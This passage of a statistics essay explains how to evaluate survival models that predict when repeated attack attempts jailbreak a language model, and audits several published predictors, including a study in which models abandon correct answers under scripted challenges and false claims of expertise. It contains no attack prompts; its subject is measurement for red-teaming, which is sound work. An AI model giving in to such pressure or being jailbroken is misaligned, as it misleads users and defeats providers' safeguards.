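Each group needs enough runs that last until the chosen attempt. If we split the eight-run example into two groups of four, the high-risk group contains runs 1, 2, 3 and 5. Its mean prediction is 74%, but none of its runs was still under observation at attempt 8, so the observed risk could be anything from 50% to 100%. The other group has a mean prediction of 34% and a Kaplan–Meier estimate of 50%, based on two failures.

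### Calibration curves

The boundaries between risk groups are arbitrary, and grouping discards information about differences within each group. Austin, Harrell and van Klaveren (2020), in *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI) for survival models*, recommend a smooth curve instead. (The second author is the Harrell of the C-index.) The difficulty is that each run either fails or doesn't, and for some runs even that is unknown, so nobody can observe a probability for a single run. Their method estimates one in three steps:

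1. For each run, take the predicted probability P of failing by a chosen attempt.
2. Fit a flexible hazard model to the observed times and failure indicators, with log(−log(1 − P)) as the only feature. Censored runs contribute for as long as they lasted.
3. Use the fitted model to estimate the actual probability of failure for each value of P.

The calibration curve plots the estimated probabilities against the predicted ones. If the predictions are right, it follows the diagonal. The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average absolute gap between the two probabilities over all runs. Austin and colleagues also report the median gap, E50, and the 90th percentile, E90. In the 300-run example, if each run's prediction equaled its group's mean and the curve passed through the three observed shares, the ICI and E50 would both be 10 percentage points and E90 would be 15.

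The curve is an estimate that depends on the model in step 2. Austin and colleagues compared a flexible hazard model with a Cox model that allows a curved relationship with P. The Cox model is easier to fit with standard software but assumes proportional hazards. In their simulations, the two models gave almost the same results when the predictor had the correct form, but the curve from the flexible hazard model tended to be closer to the truth when it did not.

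Another method replaces each run's outcome with a pseudo-value, which measures how much the run changes the overall estimate. With n runs, the pseudo-value for run i is

n × (estimate from all runs) − (n − 1) × (estimate without run i).

For run 3, which stopped after attempt 4, the pseudo-value is 8 × 0.600 − 7 × 0.619, or about 0.47, so the run counts as a little under half a failure by attempt 8. The analyst then smooths the pseudo-values against the predicted probabilities to get the calibration curve.

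### Calibration across the whole distribution

All these checks can be made for a single attempt at a time. D-calibration, short for distributional calibration, tests the whole predicted survival curve at once. For each failed run, the analyst finds the predicted probability of surviving past the time it failed. If the predicted curves are right and time is continuous, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each tenth of the range should contain about 10% of them.

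A censored run has no observed failure time, but its predicted survival probability at failure can't be higher than it was at the last observation. If observation stops when the predicted survival is 0.25, the value at failure must be below 0.25, so Haider and colleagues spread the run evenly between 0 and 0.25. The interval from 0.2 to 0.25 gets 20% of the run, and the two full tenths below it get 40% each. A chi-squared test then checks whether the totals for the ten intervals are too uneven.

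The test needs an adjustment because attack attempts come in whole numbers. If half of all runs fail on the first attempt, as predicted, those failures all have a predicted survival of 0.5 and fall into a single tenth, so the test would reject a perfect predictor. Spreading each failure evenly between the predicted survival before and after the attempt solves this.

D-calibration can also miss important errors. When Haider and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier curve as the prediction for every patient, it passed the test on all eight of their medical datasets. A Cox model with a penalty against overfitting passed on data from patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, but failed the risk-group test at all five time points they checked. *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction* (2024) explains that D-calibration is a property of the whole population and can hide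 errors within subgroups. A predictor of jailbreaks could pass even if it overestimated the risk for English requests and underestimated it for requests in other languages.

The test is especially weak for models that rarely fail. Four of Topol's 60 prompts broke Qwen 3 within ten attempts, a rate of 6.7%. A predictor that gave every prompt a 0.67% chance, ten times too low, would still pass, because the test spreads the 56 unbroken runs almost evenly over the ten intervals. The interval with the highest survival values would contain about 9.3 runs instead of 6, and the others about 5.6 each. The chi-squared statistic would be 2.0, far below the threshold of 16.9. Counting failures is much more sensitive here. If the predictions were right, the expected number of failures among the 60 prompts would be 0.4, and the chance of four or more would be less than one in a thousand.

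### The Brier score with censored runs

The Brier score can rank predictors by accuracy, which the p-values from calibration tests cannot do. At attempt t, it is the mean squared difference between each run's predicted probability of failure by then and its outcome, which is 1 if the run has failed and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and a predictor that always assigns 50% scores 0.25.

Runs 3 and 5 stopped before attempt 8, so their outcomes are unknown. Simply dropping them would give too much influence to early failures, which testers see before a run has had much chance to stop. The usual correction, inverse-probability-of-censoring weights, gives more weight to runs that were more likely to have been stopped first. As before, Q(t) is the probability that testers have not stopped a run before attempt t. The weights are:

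- 1/Q(T) for a run that failed at attempt T, if T is no later than t,
- 1/Q(t) for a run that survived attempt t,
- 0 for a run that stopped before attempt t without failing.

Each run counts separately, so the weights use 1/Q rather than the 1/Q² in Uno's version of the C-index. In the eight-run example, Q falls from 1 to 5/6 and then to 0.625, so the weights are 1, 1.2 and 1.6.

| Run | Outcome at attempt 8 | Weight | Predicted probability | Weighted squared error |
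|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed | 1 | 0.90 | 0.010 |
| 2 | Failed | 1 | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| 3 | Unknown | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 4 | Failed | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.300 |
| 5 | Unknown | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 6 | Failed | 1.6 | 0.30 | 0.784 |
| 7 | Survived | 1.6 | 0.35 | 0.196 |
| 8 | Survived | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.064 |

The errors add up to 1.394, and dividing by eight gives a Brier score of 0.174. The weights add up to eight, and each is eight times its weight in Efron's procedure for the Kaplan–Meier curve. The four failures have a combined weight of 4.8, or 60% of the total, which matches the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

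| Predictions | C-index | Mean predicted probability | Brier score at attempt 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.895 | 54% | 0.174 |
| Original divided by ten | 0.895 | 5% | 0.533 |
| 60% for every run | 0.5 | 60% | 0.240 |

The reduced predictions have a much worse Brier score than predicting 60% for every run, although they rank the runs far better. Run 6 accounts for more than half of the original predictor's error, so a score based on eight runs is very uncertain.

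The integrated Brier score averages the Brier score over a range of times. Using the Kaplan–Meier curve as the prediction for every run gives an average of 0.192 over attempts 1 to 10. A predictor can have a good average even if it is good early in a run and poor later. Predictors with similar averages can also differ in D-calibration. On data from patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, Haider and colleagues found four predictors with nearly equal integrated Brier scores, only two of which were D-calibrated.

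### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, and strictly proper if any other report does worse. For the Brier score, suppose the true probability of failure is p and the predictor reports q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the reported probability, and the squared gap is zero only when q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) shows that the weighted version has the same expected value as long as the weights are correct and every run has some chance of remaining under observation.

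The C-index does not meet even a weaker standard for ranking. Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2019), in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*, call a ranking measure proper for the risk by a fixed time if no predictor using the same information can score higher than the true risk. They give an example in which everyone has the same 63% chance of an event by time 1, but a feature affects when the events happen. Predicting the true risk gives a C-index of 50%, while a Cox model that used the feature would wrongly predict different risks and score 61.9%.

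The same thing can happen with attack runs. Suppose there are 100 requests of type A and 100 of type B, and half of each type break the model within ten attempts. All the type A failures happen on attempt 1 and all the type B failures on attempt 10. A predictor that correctly gives every request a 50% chance of breaking the model within ten attempts has a C-index of 0.5. A second predictor gives type A a 90% chance and type B a 10% chance. It is wrong for every request, but its C-index is 0.60. Its C-index is higher because of pairs in which the type A request failed first, although that timing is irrelevant to whether a request breaks the model within ten attempts. The Brier score at attempt 10 is correctly better for the first predictor, at 0.25 compared with 0.41 for the second.

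Blanche and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the cases' hazards keep the same order at all times, as they do in a Cox model with fixed features. Analysts can rarely be sure that real data meet this condition. For risk by a fixed time, Blanche and colleagues recommend the time-dependent area under the ROC curve, which only compares runs that failed by attempt t with runs that did not. In the example with types A and B, this area is 0.5 for both predictors. It only measures ranking, so dividing every prediction by ten would not change it.

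Their proof also shows that ranking cases by current hazard gives the best possible ordering at each moment. This result supports the hazard-based C-index that Gandy and Matcham propose in *A Proper Concordance Index for Time-Varying Risk* (2022).

### When the censoring weights fail

The Brier score's guarantee can fail if testers plan different limits for different requests. In the earlier example, 100 biology runs with a 1% hazard had a limit of five attempts, while hacking runs had ten. About five biology runs would fail within their limit. An analyst scoring predictions at attempt 8 with the known limits would give those five failures a weight of 1 and ignore the other 95 runs. A predictor that gave every biology run a 100% chance of failure would then get the best score, although the true risk by attempt 8 is 7.7%.

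Kvamme and Borgan found signs of this problem in data on customers of a music streaming service. They compared a survival model with a classifier that discarded censored customers and so exaggerated how many would cancel. At longer times, the classifier had the better Brier score. They solve this by scoring only cases whose planned limit reaches the time of evaluation, whether or not they failed earlier. At attempt 8, this excludes all the biology runs. The score is valid, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the biology predictions at that attempt.

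Under the known limits, a biology run cannot still be under observation at attempt 8, so its Q is zero there. Estimating a single Q for all runs keeps Q above zero, but assumes that the limits are unrelated to the type of request. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the weighted Brier score may not be proper when this assumption fails, and attributes this to the difficulty of estimating the weights rather than to the score itself. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) points out that even separate weights for each type of request may be wrong if testers abandon runs for unrecorded reasons related to the model's strength.

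*When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) finds that the survival Brier score can also become improper if some cases never fail or are still unbroken when the study ends. It then gives better scores to predictors that underestimate survival, and this bias grows with heavier censoring and at later times. The simplest way to avoid this with attack runs is to give every run the same budget and let none stop early. All the weights are then 1, and the ordinary Brier score applies at every attempt up to the budget.

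*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, 2026) instead converts each prediction into a forecast of what the testers will record, then scores that forecast. If a biology run is limited to five attempts, its prediction is scored on those five attempts. Jonkers proves that the method is proper under conditionally independent censoring, so the limit on attempts may depend on recorded features such as the type of request.

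### Calibration and discrimination in one number

A good Brier score requires probabilities that are both accurate and different for runs with different outcomes. Haider and colleagues show how to separate these two requirements when a predictor uses only a few distinct probabilities and no run is censored. If group k contains a share wₖ of the runs, has predicted probability pₖ and fails at rate qₖ, then

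Brier score = Σ wₖ(qₖ − pₖ)² + Σ wₖqₖ(1 − qₖ).

The first sum measures miscalibration. The second measures discrimination and is lowest when all the runs in a group have the same outcome. The table applies both sums to the 300-run example, in which 20%, 35% and 55% of the runs in the three groups failed.

| Predictions for the three groups | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
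| 10%, 30%, 70% (original) | 0.012 | 0.212 | 0.223 |
| 20%, 35%, 55% (corrected) | 0 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| 6%, 21%, 41% (all 14 points too low) | 0.020 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| 36.7% for every run | 0 | 0.232 | 0.232 |

The last two predictors have almost the same Brier score, but the first ranks the groups correctly and understates every risk, while the second gets the average right and does not distinguish between the groups. A red team choosing requests would prefer the first, and a provider estimating the total number of jailbreaks would prefer the second. The Brier score alone is not enough to choose between them.

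Miscalibration can be easy to fix because the corrected predictions keep their original ranking. A developer with enough new runs can adjust the probabilities without rebuilding the predictor. Fixing poor discrimination usually requires better features or a better model.

### Very rare failures

When a model rarely fails, a small absolute error in its predicted risk can be a large relative error. If a predictor gives a risk of one in a million per attempt and the true risk is one in ten thousand, the provider should expect 100 jailbreaks in a million attempts instead of the one it planned for. Multiplying all predicted risks by 100 would correct the forecast without changing the C-index.

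The other measures can also make this error look negligible. The jailbreak predictor's average gap between predicted and actual risk (its ICI) is about 0.0001. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, regard an ICI ten times larger, 0.001, as good calibration for a model of heart disease risk. The jailbreak predictor's expected Brier score is 0.01% worse than that of the true risk, because almost every attempt ends in a refusal, which both forecasts predict well.

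The logarithmic score is more sensitive to such errors. It is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the actual outcome, and *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) lists it with the Brier score among the strictly proper rules. In this example, the wrong forecast has an expected logarithmic score about 35% worse than the true one. A simpler check is to divide the number of observed failures by the number predicted, which should give about 100 here.

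Both checks need a test large enough to contain failures. In 100,000 attempts, the true risk would produce about ten failures, compared with the 0.1 predicted, and the error would be obvious. With only 300 attempts, there would be a 97% chance of seeing no failures, in which case the wrong forecast would look slightly better than the right one.

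## Evidence that good ranking can hide wrong probabilities

The C-index cannot detect wrong probabilities, but we cannot infer from this how often published predictors have a high C-index but poor probabilities. Three works from 2026 are relevant to this question. One fits predictors to conversations with language models, one reviews 92 papers and runs a simulation, and one re-examines three published predictors using other measures.

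### Language models under repeated challenge

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, ICLR 2026) studied drift in conversations by asking nine language models 700 academic questions. A scripted user challenged each correct answer up to eight times, with messages ranging from "Are you sure?" to false claims of expertise. In this study, a failure means that the model abandoned a correct answer, not that it was jailbroken.

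The researchers trained their predictors on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. They compared Cox models with a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, and with accelerated failure time (AFT) models, which have the form

log T = βx + σε,

where ε is random noise and σ sets its spread. Raising x by one multiplies every failure time by exp(β). The Weibull version has the survival function

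S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), with λ = exp(βx) and k = 1/σ.

For example, if k = 2 and λ = 6, then 64% of conversations survive round 4. With a feature that doubles λ, 64% survive round 8, and the median rises from 5 rounds to 10. Unlike a Cox model, an AFT model assumes a particular shape for the baseline.

The table gives the test results, with a forecast of 50% for every conversation added for comparison.

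| Predictor | C-index | Brier, round 1 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 7 | Round 8 | Average of 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.861 | 0.123 | 0.305 | 0.366 | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.344 |
| Weibull AFT | 0.874 | 0.123 | 0.255 | 0.267 | 0.120 | 0.027 | 0.180 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.122 | 0.249 | 0.262 | 0.152 | 0.084 | 0.190 |
| 50% for everyone | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

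The Cox model ranks conversations well, but from round 3 onwards its probabilities are worse than predicting 50% every time. A second Cox model, which allows the effect of topic changes to differ between language models, has a C-index of 0.868 and an average Brier score of 0.343. Anyone choosing by C-index would prefer either Cox model to the forest, even though the forest's average Brier score is little more than half theirs.

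The paper's description of the AFT models as having "exceptional calibration" is too generous. The Weibull model also has a worse Brier score than the 50% forecast in rounds 3 and 4, and the Brier score reflects discrimination as well as calibration.

### Why the Cox probabilities were so poor

*Time-To-Inconsistency* attributes the wrong probabilities partly to the proportional hazards assumption. In the first Cox model, the Schoenfeld test gave p = 0.032 for drift between consecutive prompts, 0.067 for drift from the earlier context, 0.156 for cumulative drift and 0.234 for prompt length. In the second Cox model, the terms that let language models differ gave p = 0.003. For a dataset of 36,951 conversation turns, these p-values are weak evidence against the assumption.

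There is a more basic problem with this explanation. The hazard in a Weibull AFT model is

h(t) = k t^(k−1) / λ^k.

When k = 2, doubling λ divides the hazard by four at every moment, so the hazard ratio is constant. The Weibull AFT model therefore assumes proportional hazards too. It still has one of the best Brier scores in the study, so something other than that assumption must account for most of the gap.

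The fault seems more likely to lie in how the researchers turned the Cox model's output into probabilities. Breslow's estimator sets the baseline so that the expected number of failures in each round of the training data matches the observed number. Even a badly specified Cox model should therefore get the overall failure rate roughly right. But this model's features change from round to round, so the researchers had to choose which rounds' values to use when drawing a conversation's survival curve. A poor choice could leave every curve much too high. If so, the poor probabilities are a problem with this particular forecast rather than a general weakness of Cox regression, though the C-index did not reveal the fault in either case.

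The published descriptions also leave some doubt about which model produced the reported results. One version of the paper includes a frailty term for each conversation in the Cox model and measures context drift from the user's earlier prompts. The anonymous version submitted for review has no frailty term and measures drift from the whole conversation, including the language model's replies. Both report a C-index of 0.861 for the basic Cox model.

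### A Brier score of exactly zero

A log-normal AFT model, in which the logarithm of the failure time follows a bell curve, has a Brier score of 0.000 at round 8, which, taken literally, means its predictions were almost perfect. In another of the paper's tables, 88 of the 140 test conversations failed and 52 never did. To score zero on those, a model would have to give all 88 failures a probability of failure near 100% and all 52 survivors a probability near 0%. The log-normal model's earlier scores, such as 0.265 at round 4, don't suggest such skill.

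The probable cause is the treatment of conversations that were unbroken at the end. Their recorded time is 8, the same as for a failure in round 8. The usual weighted formula counts a case as a survivor at time t only if its recorded time is later than t, so no conversation counts as a survivor at round 8. Dropping the unbroken conversations, or counting them as failures, has much the same effect. The table shows the result of applying each rule to 88 failures and 52 survivors.

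| Treatment of the 52 survivors | Score for "everyone fails" | Score for 63% for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as survivors (correct) | 0.371 | 0.233 |
| Given no weight by the strict formula | 0 | 0.087 |
| Dropped | 0 | 0.138 |
| Counted as failures | 0 | 0.138 |

All three incorrect rules give a perfect score to the false forecast that everyone fails. The paper defines its score as the squared error between predictions and "observed outcomes" and does not mention censoring weights, so it could have used any of the three.

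The scores in the other rounds suggest the problem may extend beyond round 8. If a share F of conversations has failed, a forecast of F for every conversation scores F(1 − F). That score peaks at 0.25 when half have failed and falls back to zero only when all have. The Weibull model's scores follow nearly the same path, rising from 0.123 to 0.267 and then falling to 0.027, as they would if the scoring counted hardly any conversations as survivors by the end.

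The 140 conversations may not be typical. Conversations have at most nine turns each, so 36,951 turns require more than 4,100 conversations, and a fifth of those would be over 800. But 140 is exactly a fifth of the 700 questions, which suggests one conversation per question.

If round 8 is the only problem, we can average over the first seven rounds instead. That average is 0.329 for the Cox model, 0.202 for the Weibull model, 0.205 for the forest and 0.206 for the log-normal model. The Cox model is still much worse, but the other three are nearly equal.

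The Cox model's probabilities also look wrong under every rule in the table. To score 0.446 at round 8, it must have given the failed conversations a typical survival probability of about 67% if survivors were dropped or counted as failures, and about 84% under the other two rules. Only 37% of the 140 conversations survived. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the model was much too optimistic, but the size of the AFT models' advantage remains uncertain.

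### Predictors that can see how long a conversation lasted

A separate problem with the C-indices is that the AFT models used drift summaries for whole conversations, including the running total that grows with a conversation's length. If the records stop at the first wrong answer, a low total reveals an early failure.

The scripted challenges make this worse. The user's messages come from eight fixed templates, and only the question and the suggested wrong answer vary. If the templates came in the same order, two conversations would have nearly the same drift in each round, so their total drift would mostly reflect the number of rounds. If every message added the same amount, ranking conversations by their totals, with the lowest as the riskiest, would give a C-index of 1, even though the predictor would measure only how many rounds each conversation lasted. Testing on new conversations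 would not expose the error, because their totals would also reflect the number of rounds.

It is unclear whether the records stop at the first wrong answer. The number of turns, 36,951, is not a multiple of eight or nine, so some conversations must be shorter than others. Stopping at the first failure would explain this, but so would missing responses. Even if all conversations ran to the end, the summaries would include messages sent after the time being predicted. A fair test would calculate drift from, say, the first three rounds and use it to predict failures in rounds 4 to 8.

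The Cox models used drift only up to the current round, so part of the AFT models' lead in both measures may come from the extra information.

The researchers also turned an AFT model into an alarm. In each round it calculates the probability of failure within the next two:

1 − S(t + 2) / S(t).

The AFT model raised an alert before 76% of the 88 failures and in 19% of the 52 conversations that never failed. A simple threshold on drift raised one before 62% of the failures and in 32% of the conversations that never failed. About 87% of the conversations the AFT model flagged went on to fail, compared with 76% of those the threshold flagged and 63% of all conversations. The median alert came two rounds before failure.

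An alarm like this can work without correct probabilities. The researchers chose the alert level that worked best on the training data, so if every predicted risk were half as large, they would have set the level half as high and raised the same alerts. But if the survival curves used summaries of the whole conversation, the alarm depended on information that is unavailable during a live conversation.

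### The argument against relying on the C-index

Lillelund and colleagues want researchers to stop using the C-index as the default measure. Their argument has four premises:

1. A measure supports only claims about what it measures. A paper that promises accurate failure times or probabilities has to evaluate those.
2. The C-index measures only the order of cases.
3. Many papers promise times or probabilities but rely on the C-index.
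4. With censored data, every common measure depends on an assumption about why observation stopped, and researchers rarely state or defend that assumption.

They conclude that many published comparisons are unreliable, and that researchers should choose a measure only after identifying the predictor's purpose and stating their assumptions about censoring. The predictor and the measure should also rest on the same assumptions about censoring. One of their examples is HACSurv, a method designed for censoring that depends on the failure time. Its developers evaluated it with measures that assume no such dependence, though they acknowledged the problem.

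The third premise rests on a review of 92 machine-learning and medical papers from 2023 to 2025. Harrell's C-index appears in 62 of them, a Brier score with censoring weights in 26, and D-calibration in nine. The review team judged whether each paper's measures suited its aims and whether it dealt with censoring. By their count, about 72% of the papers fell short on at least one of these criteria.

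The 72% counts papers that missed at least one of two criteria, although the paper describes it as the share whose measures do not match their aims. According to the labels in the appendix, 26 papers met both criteria, 32 met one and 34 met neither. Going by the short explanations beside the labels, about 23 of the 32 used suitable measures and fell short only on censoring. That leaves about 43 papers with unsuitable or missing measures, which is still a lot at 47%.

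The labels also involve judgement. Nine of the papers are by Lillelund or Qi, two members of the team, and seven of those nine met both criteria, compared with 19 of the other 83. That may reflect their care, but labels from independent reviewers would have been more convincing. The paper also contradicts itself in one case, where the main text criticises a predictor of kidney disease for reporting only Harrell's C-index but the appendix credits it with measuring the error in its predicted times. The search terms included "c-index" and the names of other measures, and the team accepts that its sample may over-represent machine-learning and biomedical work.

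### A simulation in which the Brier score fails as well

The evidence for the fourth premise is the simulation in which dependent censoring lowered a Cox model's true C-index. Lillelund and colleagues generated 10,000 cases with ten features and repeated the experiment 100 times for each kind of censoring. When censoring was dependent, cases that would fail early also tended to leave observation early, so the Cox model overestimated survival.

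Da Silva and Alvares reran the simulation and listed the average error of each measure. Adding those errors to the true values gives the values an analyst without the true failure times would have seen. Kendall's τ, a correlation based on ranks, measures the strength of dependence.

| Censoring | True C-index | Harrell's estimate | True integrated Brier score | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
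| Random | 0.634 | 0.637 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| Dependent, τ = 0.25 | 0.628 | 0.644 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Dependent, τ = 0.50 | 0.618 | 0.668 | 0.199 | 0.083 |
| Dependent, τ = 0.75 | 0.609 | 0.714 | 0.245 | 0.058 |

The true C-index falls by only 0.025, while the true Brier score nearly triples, ending close to the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast. The model still ranks cases in roughly the same order, but its probabilities have become almost useless. A fall of 0.025 would be hard to notice in practice because the true C-index had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03 across repetitions.

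However, an analyst with real data would not see the true Brier score either. The weighted estimate of it improves from 0.095 to 0.058 as the predictions get worse. Harrell's estimate also improves, and Uno's estimate overstates the C-index even more, reaching about 0.746. Replacing the C-index with the Brier score would therefore not have revealed the problem. The simulation is good evidence both that the C-index responds weakly to wrong probabilities and that using a proper score does not correct the bias when runs stop for reasons related to their jailbreak risk.

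It also has little to do with excellent ranking, because a C-index of 0.634 is modest to begin with.

### An audit of three published predictors

Da Silva and Alvares looked for the same problem outside medicine and simulations. They rebuilt published models that predict hard-drive failures, defaults on peer-to-peer loans and users leaving question-and-answer websites. The original papers had all reported a C-index but no measure of calibration. Three papers chosen this way can show that the problem occurs, but not how common it is.

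The hard-drive model is a Cox regression on data from the storage company Backblaze. Its C-index was 0.9595, close to the published 0.958, but it failed the D-calibration test with a p-value of about 10⁻¹³⁶. The table compares its average predictions with what happened. The last column shows the average gap between predicted and observed risk across five risk groups.

| Months | Predicted failures | Observed failures | Observed ÷ predicted | Average gap |
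|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.1% | 4.3% | 1.37 | 1.8 points |
| 24 | 8.3% | 9.6% | 1.16 | 2.1 points |
| 36 | 12.4% | 14.6% | 1.17 | 2.5 points |

The tiny p-value mostly reflects the size of the sample. Each of the test's ten intervals should contain 10% of the drives, and the actual shares were off by an average of 1.8 percentage points. With 17,826 drives, chance cannot explain gaps of that size, but a sample of 100 drives with the same gaps would usually pass. All seven models in the audit failed the test, with average gaps between 0.9 and 3.3 points, so failing it does not distinguish a slightly wrong predictor from a useless one.

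How much the error matters depends on how the predictions are used. The model predicted about 558 failures by 12 months, and 766 occurred. An operator with 1,000 similar drives who relied on the model would buy 31 spares but need 43, a shortage that is easy to correct. If the operator only wanted to replace the 50 riskiest drives, correcting the average would not change which drives were replaced.

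The audit tested the model on the same drives used to fit it, because a version fitted to only part of the data did not converge. Its errors on new drives could well be larger.

The choice of drives may matter more than the calibration error. To match the original study, da Silva and Alvares included every failed drive but only healthy drives more than seven years old. This left out about 19,000 of the 37,038 drives of that type. If the company watched all the excluded drives for at least a year, the whole fleet's 12-month failure rate would be about 2.1%, half the rate observed in the sample. The model predicted 3.1%, which was too low for the sample but would be too high for the fleet.

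The C-index of 0.9595 is also doubtful. The features came from each drive's last day under observation and included its total hours of use. For a drive that runs continuously, those hours are close to the failure time the model is supposed to predict, much as a drift total can reveal the length of a conversation. Removing three features related to age and use lowered the C-index to 0.868. In an earlier attempt with the full set of drives, removing the hours alone lowered it by 0.28. Da Silva and Alvares interpret that earlier model as largely restating that older drives fail more often. Using features from the last day is a more serious problem, because nobody has them when making a forecast.

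The version of the index mattered about as much as the features. Uno's version gave 0.868 for the complete model, 0.09 below Harrell's.

### Do the C-index and the Brier score pick the same winner?

Within each field, da Silva and Alvares ranked the models by C-index and again by integrated Brier score. The two rankings agreed for the hard drives and the websites, but for the loans one was the reverse of the other.

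| Loan model | Published C-index | C-index in the audit | Integrated Brier score in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Cox | 0.659 | 0.656 | 0.547 |
| Boosted Cox | 0.674 | 0.650 | 0.481 |

This is weak evidence for a real conflict. The comparison includes only two models, and the test for a reversal was not significant after correction (p = 0.16). The audit also did not fully reproduce the boosted model, whose settings the original paper does not completely describe. With the published C-indices, the boosted model would come first on both measures.

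The Brier scores also look suspect. Both are about twice the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would score, yet the same two models had average gaps of only 1.9 and 3.3 points in the D-calibration test. Very large or poorly estimated censoring weights could have inflated the scores this much.

A correctly calculated Brier score is easy to misread without a baseline. In the website data, one model's score worsened from 0.163 at 12 months to 0.194 at 36 months, but the score of a Kaplan–Meier curve used as the forecast for every user also worsened, from 0.189 to 0.226. The model's error was about 14% lower than the curve's at both times, so prediction had become harder and the model had kept its advantage.

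### Loan defaults and early repayment

In the loan audit, treating early repayment as ordinary censoring gave a 12-month default risk of 22.2%. The Aalen–Johansen estimator, which treats early repayment as a competing event, gave 20.0%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for borrowers with the safest credit rating and 3.9 percentage points for those with the riskiest.

In a group of loans the size of the test set (6,457), the 2.2-point gap is about 140 defaults that would never happen. A lender who compared a predictor with the higher figure could reject accurate forecasts as too optimistic. This result concerns the figure used for comparison, and da Silva and Alvares stress that it does not show any error in the Cox models' own predictions.

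Neither the C-index nor the review of 92 papers revealed this problem. In the review, Lillelund and colleagues marked the original loan study as correctly evaluated because it used Uno's C-index to assess the ranking of borrowers and corrected for censoring. Their criteria did not cover whether the censored loans included competing events.

### Two defences of the C-index

Lillelund and colleagues argue that good ranking does not guarantee good probabilities, and that methods trained only to rank have performed poorly on error and calibration measures. They are responding to the objection that the C-index suits developers of general methods, who have no single application in mind, because it does not depend on the baseline risk and usually improves along with other measures.

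The audit gives this objection some support. In two fields the same model scored best on both the C-index and the Brier score, and this might also be true in the third. But the best of several models may still not give probabilities that are good enough to use. If the Cox model's scores in *Time-To-Inconsistency* are even roughly right, the paper is also a counterexample to the claim that the measures improve together, because its Cox models rank conversations better than the forest but give much worse probabilities.

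The other objection is that researchers need familiar measures to compare their results with earlier work, and that any bias from censoring affects all predictors on a dataset equally. Lillelund and colleagues reply that the bias can differ between predictors that make different assumptions about censoring, and that the lack of a better measure does not justify a strong claim. This reply is plausible, but their simulation does not test it, because it varies the censoring but always uses a Cox model and so never compares two kinds of predictor on the same data.

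Despite the title of their paper, *Stop Chasing the C-index*, Lillelund and colleagues recommend the C-index when the aim is to rank cases, such as patients competing for a scarce treatment. For new general-purpose methods, they want at least one measure each of ranking, error and calibration. For decisions at a fixed time, they suggest evaluating the risk at that time, as kidney doctors do with two-year and five-year risks.

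Sierra and colleagues make the more modest request that researchers report exactly how they calculated the index. This matters because the audit found that, on the simulated data with τ = 0.50, one Python package overstated Uno's C-index by 0.135 and another by 0.066. The 0.069 difference between the packages is almost three times the fall in the true C-index from random censoring to the strongest dependence.

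## Lower bounds on the number of safe responses

A provider deciding how many times users may regenerate an answer needs a number of attempts rather than a ranking or a probability. A lower predictive bound is such a number, L, chosen so that the first failure comes at attempt L or later with a stated probability, such as 90%.

If every attempt has the same independent chance p of failure, the probability of reaching attempt L without a failure is (1 − p)^(L − 1). The 90% lower bound is the largest L for which this probability is at least 0.9. For p = 0.001, the bound is 106, because the chance of 105 safe responses in a row is 90.03% and the chance of 106 is 89.94%. The first failure takes 1,000 attempts on average, but about a tenth of runs fail before attempt 106.

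The value of p is unknown for a new prompt, but a survival curve can give one bound for all prompts. In Topol's experiment, 54 of 60 prompts had not broken Llama 3.2 after ten attempts, so the estimated 90% lower bound for another prompt from the same mix is 11 attempts. With only 60 prompts, the true chance of surviving ten attempts could be as low as 81% (one-sided 95% confidence). The bound is also the same for easy and hard requests.

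Davidov and colleagues, who presented their method at the AISTATS conference in May 2026, calculate a separate bound for each prompt. The idea comes from medicine. *Conformalized Survival Analysis for General Right-Censored Data* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) calculated lower bounds on patients' survival times. When a patient dies, researchers often do not know when follow-up would otherwise have ended. Testers of language models set every such limit themselves, which makes the calculation simpler.

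### How the calibration works

The method starts by predicting quantiles. For a prompt x, the quantile q(τ, x) is the attempt before which the prompt fails with probability τ. If the predictions were perfect, q(0.10, x) would be the 90% bound. Real predictors make errors, so Davidov and colleagues use held-out prompts to find the τ that gives the intended error rate. This kind of correction, called conformal prediction, works for any predictor as long as new prompts come from the same population as the held-out ones.

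1. Train the predictor on one set of prompts and keep another set of n prompts for calibration.
2. Before sampling any calibration responses, choose the highest level worth considering and calculate each prompt's quantile at that level, up to a cap M. Call the result f(x). Give the prompt a budget of f(x) attempts with probability π(x), and otherwise a budget of zero.
3. For each candidate level τ, count the tested prompts that failed before q(τ, x). Weight each failure by 1/π(x) and divide the total by n. This estimates the share of all prompts that would fail before their bound.
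4. Pick the largest τ for which this estimate, and the estimate at every lower level, is at most 10%. The bound for a new prompt is its quantile at that level, again capped at M.

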